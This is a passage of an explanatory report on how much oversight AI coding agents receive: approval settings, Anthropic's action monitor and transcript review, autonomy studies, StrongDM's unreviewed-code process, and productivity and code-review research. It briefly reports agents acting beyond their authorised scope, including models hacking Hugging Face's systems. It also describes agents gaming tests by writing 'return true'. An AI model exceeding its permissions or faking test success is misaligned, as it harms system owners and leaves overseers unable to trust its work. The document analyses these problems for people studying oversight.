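A new product has none of these advantages at first. Suppose the shop from the earlier examples wants a program that recommends gifts. Tests can check that it suggests five in-stock items within a second, but not whether customers like the suggestions, and the owner may want something different after seeing the first version. Lattner writes that there is "no test suite for an idea that does not exist". The agents in Anthropic's game experiment had the same difficulty.

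Gergely thinks others could repeat the Bun port if they have a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, an extremely thorough test suite and the money for tokens. Many older programs lack good tests, so their owners would have to write tests first, while they can still run the old version to see what output to expect.

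## Where people still direct and approve the work

Carlini and Sumner had agents do nearly all the coding, but they chose the goals themselves and made most of the decisions about checking the work. People who call such a project autonomous, or say it needed minimal oversight, can mean several things.

### Four meanings of minimal oversight

People who say an agent worked autonomously may mean that it ran for a long time unattended, that few of its actions needed approval, that it chose what to work on, or that nobody examined the result before it went into use. A project can have very little oversight of one kind and a lot of another.

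If the shop's owner leaves an agent working unattended in a sandbox for eight hours overnight, and a programmer reads every changed line in the morning, none of the agent's work reaches customers without a person's consent. An agent that works for only two minutes, but changes the prices on the live website before anyone looks, is far more dangerous despite its shorter run.

People often settle the details of a goal during the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 turns. A turn runs from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of these turns, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in another 13%. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions by users, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing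 technical context or a correction.

### From asking every time to a sandbox

At the strictest setting, which is Claude Code's default, the harness needs the user's approval before every action. The comma bug fix described earlier would have produced about a dozen requests, including one to search for "csv" and two to run the same tests.

Most users soon want fewer approval requests, so harnesses let them approve some kinds of action in advance. A user might allow the agent to read any file and run the tests but still want to approve everything else individually. Such rules can permit more than they seem to. A command that runs the tests also runs whatever code the agent has written, so someone who approves that command in advance has also approved running that code.

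Software can also approve work in place of people. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and a monitor checked each action before it happened. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 21,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People saw only the 50 or so most urgent.

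The loosest safe arrangement lets the agent do anything inside a sandbox and ask the user only when it needs to reach something outside, such as a website. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes systems that go further and take their tasks from a backlog, with a person stepping in only when something fails.

The safety of a sandbox depends on how well it contains what is inside and on what people choose to put there. AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, and laboratories paused some of their work in response. OpenAI, for example, paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

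Asking for approval every time is safer only if people read the requests. Anthropic's block rate is about one action in 47,000. At ten seconds per action, a person would take about 130 hours, or more than three working weeks, to review that many, and hardly anyone would still be reading carefully by the end. The monitor may block harmless actions and miss harmful ones, so the true rate of dangerous requests could be higher or lower.

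The effort of refusing also encourages people to approve by habit. A refusal stops the work and the user has to suggest an alternative, while a careless approval usually has no visible consequence. Some requests are also hard to judge, such as a long shell command in the middle of a task the user has not followed. Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, and says it matters more that they can see what an agent is doing and intervene. The arithmetic supports this position, though Anthropic also benefits from it because it sells agents.

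### How much freedom agents get in practice

In late 2025, most agents in business use took only a few steps on their own. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed agent developers from 28 July to 29 October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems whose developers answered the question about steps, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. An agent limited to ten steps could not have finished the comma bug fix.

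With only 60 answers, the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Pan and colleagues also recruited many respondents through their own professional networks and events, and they advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The systems came from 26 fields, including finance and healthcare, so the survey provides little evidence about coding agents specifically.

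Coding agents may get more freedom because compilers and tests can check their work. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams. Only one let its agent explore without a set procedure, and that team kept the agent in a sandbox and ran strict automatic checks on its output. On other teams, developers often limited what an agent could do instead of watching each step. One team's agent investigated faults in a running system and wrote reports, but could not change the system. Engineers read the reports and made the repairs.

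Anthropic's study, published on 18 February 2026, has much more data on coding, covering millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September and more than 45 minutes by early January. That threshold then fell a little while the number of users doubled.

The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic concludes that existing models could already work more independently than users allowed. The conclusion is reasonable, but turn length is a poor measure of independence because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. Turn length also can't be compared directly with METR's time horizons, which are based on how long a task would take a person.

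New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

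Part of the difference may come from who the experienced users are. The data include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have given it more freedom from the start. An interruption shows that somebody was watching, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they missed.

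Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls that other companies' software had made through its models. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares involving a person are probably lower.

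A study of Anthropic staff published on 16 October 2026 found that, by August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Yet agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve something.

Setting up, directing and supervising AI also rose from 10% of the interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) notes that the agents' hours measure computing and tool use, not how much useful work they did. Some of the waiting may also be harmless, for instance if people leave a session open while they do something else. But employees in the study described checking and coordination as important limits on how many more agents they could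 use.

### How much of their research the laboratories hand over

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The term refers to how Anthropic rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
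|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then builds, tests and deploys a solution by itself | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | About 64% or more |
| AL0 to AL2 | Helps less, or is not involved | Under 10% |

The share at AL4 had been below 1% in February. Even at AL4, a person still gives the instruction and supervises, so "leads" does not mean that Claude chooses the research. The last two figures in the table follow from Anthropic's combined share of more than 90% for AL3 and above.

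凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic calculated the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

Work records avoid some of the weaknesses of asking staff for their impressions. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. But the newer index depends on Claude to judge Claude's contribution. The records may also miss work that leaves few written traces, such as a conversation in which two researchers drop an idea.

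METR's external study of Anthropic in the autumn, described earlier, found that the company's researchers used the models mainly as assistants and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR saw signs that such contributions could soon become more important. Its description of how researchers used the models is compatible with the index, in which Claude worked under close direction in most of the tasks.

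In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, it also found that in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

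If agents succeed at 40 out of 100 such tasks, and more than half of those successes involved an intervention, then fewer than 20 came from agents working without help. The accuracy of this split depends on how well OpenAI's automatic classifier judged the sessions, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. A one-word correction and a complete change of plan also count equally as interventions.

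The interventions fit Naam's view that METR's chart overstates what AI can do in practice. An agent that needs a correction halfway through might have failed METR's version of the task, where nobody can help. But some of the corrections may have been unnecessary, and an agent that needs help can also be useful. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent and gets four hours of work in return has saved a lot of time.

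Both companies say that people decide what to research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a tiny part of it, even though agents were doing more of every kind of work in August than in January. But the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

### Code that nobody reads

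A small team at StrongDM, a security software company, removed people from the last stage, accepting the code. McCarthy (2026) sets out the team's two main rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: people must not write code or review it. McCarthy, StrongDM's technical head, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025. Its members write specifications and shape the tests, and agents write and revise the code until it passes.

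Ordinary tests were not enough because StrongDM's agents sometimes passed them by writing `return true`, which reports success without doing anything. The team therefore describes complete tasks from a user's point of view and often stores these "scenarios" outside the codebase, much as SWE-bench hides its tests from the agents. For example, a new employee might join the company, ask for access to a shared folder and receive it.

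Because much of the software itself contains AI agents, the same scenario can turn out differently each time. StrongDM runs the scenarios many times and has a language model judge the results:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

StrongDM's software manages people's access to products such as Slack and Google Drive, so the scenarios need services like these to act on. The company had agents build working imitations of six of them, which lets it run thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing a real service. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from the services' public documentation. The imitations also had to work with popular existing programs written for the real services. This check is useful because it does not depend on a model's opinion, but it covers only the functions that those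 programs use.

An average like satisfaction can hide a serious fault. Suppose StrongDM runs 40 scenarios 25 times each, and 985 of the 1,000 runs succeed, for a score of 98.5%. If all 15 failures occur in the scenario where an employee leaves the company and should lose access, that scenario fails 60% of the time, and many former employees can still open confidential files. A team can avoid this by setting a separate minimum score for each important scenario. McCarthy does not say whether StrongDM does so, and reports no satisfaction scores.

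Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the judge and the writer are the same kind of technology and may overlook the same mistakes. In the software design study described earlier, a reviewer using the writer's own model did not help, which supports this concern. McCarthy does not say which models write the code and which judge it. People shape the scenarios, which brings in some outside judgement, but a mistake that no scenario covers can still reach customers.

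The article also discusses who would be responsible if a fault in unread code let an intruder in. The candidates include the engineers who designed the process, the company that sold the product and the company that made the model. Software contracts already disclaim most liability, however carefully people have reviewed the code, so a customer's contractual rights might be much the same. But the customer would find it harder to judge the risk before buying, because there is no industry standard for what satisfaction score is high enough or how to audit software made this way.

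People may also lose the ability to take over from agents. According to the article, if nobody on a team has read the code for years, nobody will know why it failed or how to repair it. Agents could do some of the diagnosis and repair, as Codex did with the C compiler's bugs. But it took an expert, Regehr, to find those bugs, and a team that had stopped reading code would have less of that expertise.

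Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, was impressed by the imitated services but surprised to see security software built from unreviewed code. Another concern was the price, since McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. That level of use has since become less unusual at the laboratories. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and the top tenth by use more than $7,000.

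## Review, merging and productivity after agents write the code

StrongDM accepts agents' code without reading it. Elsewhere, people usually still have to review, merge and release an agent's change before customers can use it, and maintain it afterwards. If these steps take as long as before, writing code faster may only lengthen the queue of unreleased changes.

### Does AI speed up the writing?

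METR (2026) describes two randomised trials. The first ran from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it, so AI is the most likely cause of any clear difference in average time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

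The second trial began in August 2025 with ten developers from the first, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals ran from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers the second result unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

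Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no benefit. One participant admitted to avoiding this kind of task.

Working time also became harder to record because developers often did something else while an agent ran. METR thinks the trial probably understates the benefit and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it cannot say by how much.

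Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how much such impressions had differed from measured results.

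### A company that doubled its pull requests

Another approach is to follow developers before and after they start using AI, as *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does at a mid-sized software company. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technical head set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

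Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues used difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month before adopting AI to 32 afterwards, a 1.6-fold increase, while coworkers whose AI use has not changed go from 20 to 24 over the same months, a 1.2-fold increase. The estimated effect of AI is 1.6/1.2, or about 1.33. The comparison removes lasting differences between developers and anything that affects everyone at once, such as pressure from the target. The study's main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use reached in April 2026.

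The estimate is causal only if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output was flat in the months before they adopted AI, which supports this assumption. But the developers chose when to start, and someone might take up AI in the same month as they begin a busy new project. Some developers in the comparison group also used AI. Of the 113 with no recorded use, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. Their AI use would make the estimate too low.

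The estimated effect also varied with the statistical method, from 14% to 42% when averaged over all the months after adoption, and the lower estimates could be due to chance. AI probably raised output at this company, but the figure of 1.46 makes the size of the effect look much more certain than it is.

The tools also improved during the study, so He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models from that of practice with AI. As a check, they added an imaginary model release in August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The gain grew with use, from about 12% when a developer started to roughly double after nine months, but it is unclear how much of that growth came from better models.

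A target for pull requests also gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. They do not seem to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But more lines do not necessarily mean more useful work, because AI-written code can be verbose.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him. Epoch AI instead has three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. This is closer to measuring productivity than counting lines is, but it doesn't measure whether the change is useful.

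He and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, where the gain was about 44%. In repositories from before 2022, the gain was about 12%, which could be due to chance.

### The review queue

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold from the early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each person had about twice as many to review.

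| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so these percentages mean that roughly 2.4 times as many had a human review and 1.7 times as many had a written comment. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment.

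AI can review any number of changes almost immediately, so delays now affect the changes that still need a person's attention. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged changes with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer changes went through careful human review. Late in the study, the company began merging some changes with only AI review and automatic approval.

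The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. The share that went unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. He and colleagues treat this as a minor change, but it could also mean that reviewers were still rejecting bad work. Bug fixes grew faster than new features (2.6-fold compared with 2.1-fold, at the level of AI use in April 2026), but the records do not show whether the bugs were old or came from the new code. Developers were not disproportionately likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after merging their own AI-written changes. None of these measures would detect unnoticed faults or code that was slowly becoming harder to change.

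The study also did not measure what the AI reviewers missed, and He and colleagues write that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools. AI reviewers probably miss some bugs like the shop's outdated prices, which came from two changes that each worked alone. A reviewer that looks at one pull request at a time may approve both, whereas a person who had reviewed the first might remember it when reading the second.

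Automatic checks can also miss reasons for rejecting a change that are obvious to someone who knows the project, as maintainers' verdicts on benchmark patches showed. A second purpose of human review is to spread knowledge of the code through a team.

### Merge rates in public repositories

Open-source projects are a harder test for agents because the people who decide whether to accept a change often do not work with the person who submitted it. Agents' pull requests there have become more likely to be reviewed, the opposite of the trend at the company. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent-written pull requests without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written ones. The sample contains only repositories that receive agents' work, so it does not represent GitHub as a whole.

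Researchers now have large collections of pull requests written by AI agents, most recently the 71,677 from six agents in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026). *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests in fairly popular repositories, with at least 500 GitHub stars each. The projects had merged 6,774 of them, or 61%.

Agents' work does worse than people's in the same projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than ones the same developers had written themselves. Comparing work by the same developers makes this fairly strong evidence, because a developer's reputation affects whether a project accepts their work. But the developers may have used Claude Code for different kinds of tasks than the ones they did themselves.

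Projects merge agents' pull requests more often when people are more involved. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026), projects merged about 48% of pull requests in which the agent both wrote and committed the code, 64% when a person committed the agent's code, and 82% when a person was recorded as doing both. People may improve the code before they commit it, or they may put their names only to changes that already look good. The same study found that merge rates fell by about 12 percentage points after a project added a second agent, possibly because the second agent's changes were worse.

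Rejection is a poor measure of how often agents fail, because projects also close pull requests that duplicate other work or that nobody finishes reviewing. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests were clear failures by the agent. If that share also applied to the 11,048 pull requests above, clear failures would make up about 14% of the total, compared with the 39% that projects rejected. The true share could be higher, because reviewers often leave no explanation. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 717 closed pull requests that found no visible reason for a third of the rejections.

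### From merged code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to see how far the gains in coding carry through to finished software. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

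| Output | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, because developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. This was less likely the year before.

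People may also adopt a tool just as they are about to get busy. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI, a paid GitHub subscription and the packaging tool Docker, and found very small effects. Adopters and the developers they were matched with had also followed the same trend before adoption. These checks make it likely that the AI tools caused much of the increase, though developers who adopt AI may still differ from those who adopt other products.

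The 180% is an average of individual percentage changes. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The tools had larger effects on less active developers, so total output probably rose by less than 180%.

The figures for commits and releases also come from different groups. The method compares output with its level before adoption, so it leaves out anyone who had published no releases in the preceding weeks. Among users of OpenAI's Codex, the result for commits covers 41,139 developers, while the result for releases covers only 3,033. A team that publishes a new version every month may also put twice as much into each one without publishing more often.

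Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If human effort stays fixed, the gain at the next stage is:

gain = (θ × A^(−3) + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

A is the factor by which the earlier stage's output grows, and θ is the weight of that output in the next stage. With θ = 0.5, chosen for illustration, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%, which is about the most that any amount of code could add. A company can do better by moving people from writing code to reviewing it, which the formula does not allow for. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer as advising companies to find where people spend too much of their time and see how AI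 can help there.

More app releases have not yet led to more use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, but has hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users.

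The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The measure also leaves out companies' internal software and improvements to existing apps, which account for much of what agents do. It is good evidence against a boom in popular new apps, but weak evidence that the additional code has no value.

### Maintaining the code

After a project merges a change, its developers have to maintain it. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes which found that acceptance was a poor indicator of the code's quality after merging. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research in which developers changed agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct a mistake. The company study's review of earlier work mentions conflicting results from a study in which agents' code changed more often than human code, and from a controlled experiment in which code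 written with AI was no harder for other developers to build on.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Adopters were identified by the configuration files Cursor leaves in a repository. In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. By the third month, the gain had disappeared.

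Cursor's effects on quality lasted. Warnings from a program that checks code for likely faults rose by 30%, and code complexity rose by 42%. The complexity score rises with features that make code hard to follow, such as conditions inside other conditions. Because it covers the whole codebase, it usually rises as a program grows, even if the new code is as clear as the old. When He, Miller and colleagues accounted for codebase size and pace of development, Cursor's effect on warnings disappeared, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%.

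More complex code slowed later work, but not enough to explain why the early speed gain vanished. According to He, Miller and colleagues, complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the gain. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. They could not check this directly, because a configuration file shows only that somebody in the project set Cursor up. However, the gain did last in months when developers were still updating the file, which fits their explanation.

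All of these projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and its agent became the default mode only in February 2025. The main results were the same for projects that adopted it before and after that change, but 2026 models may write simpler code.
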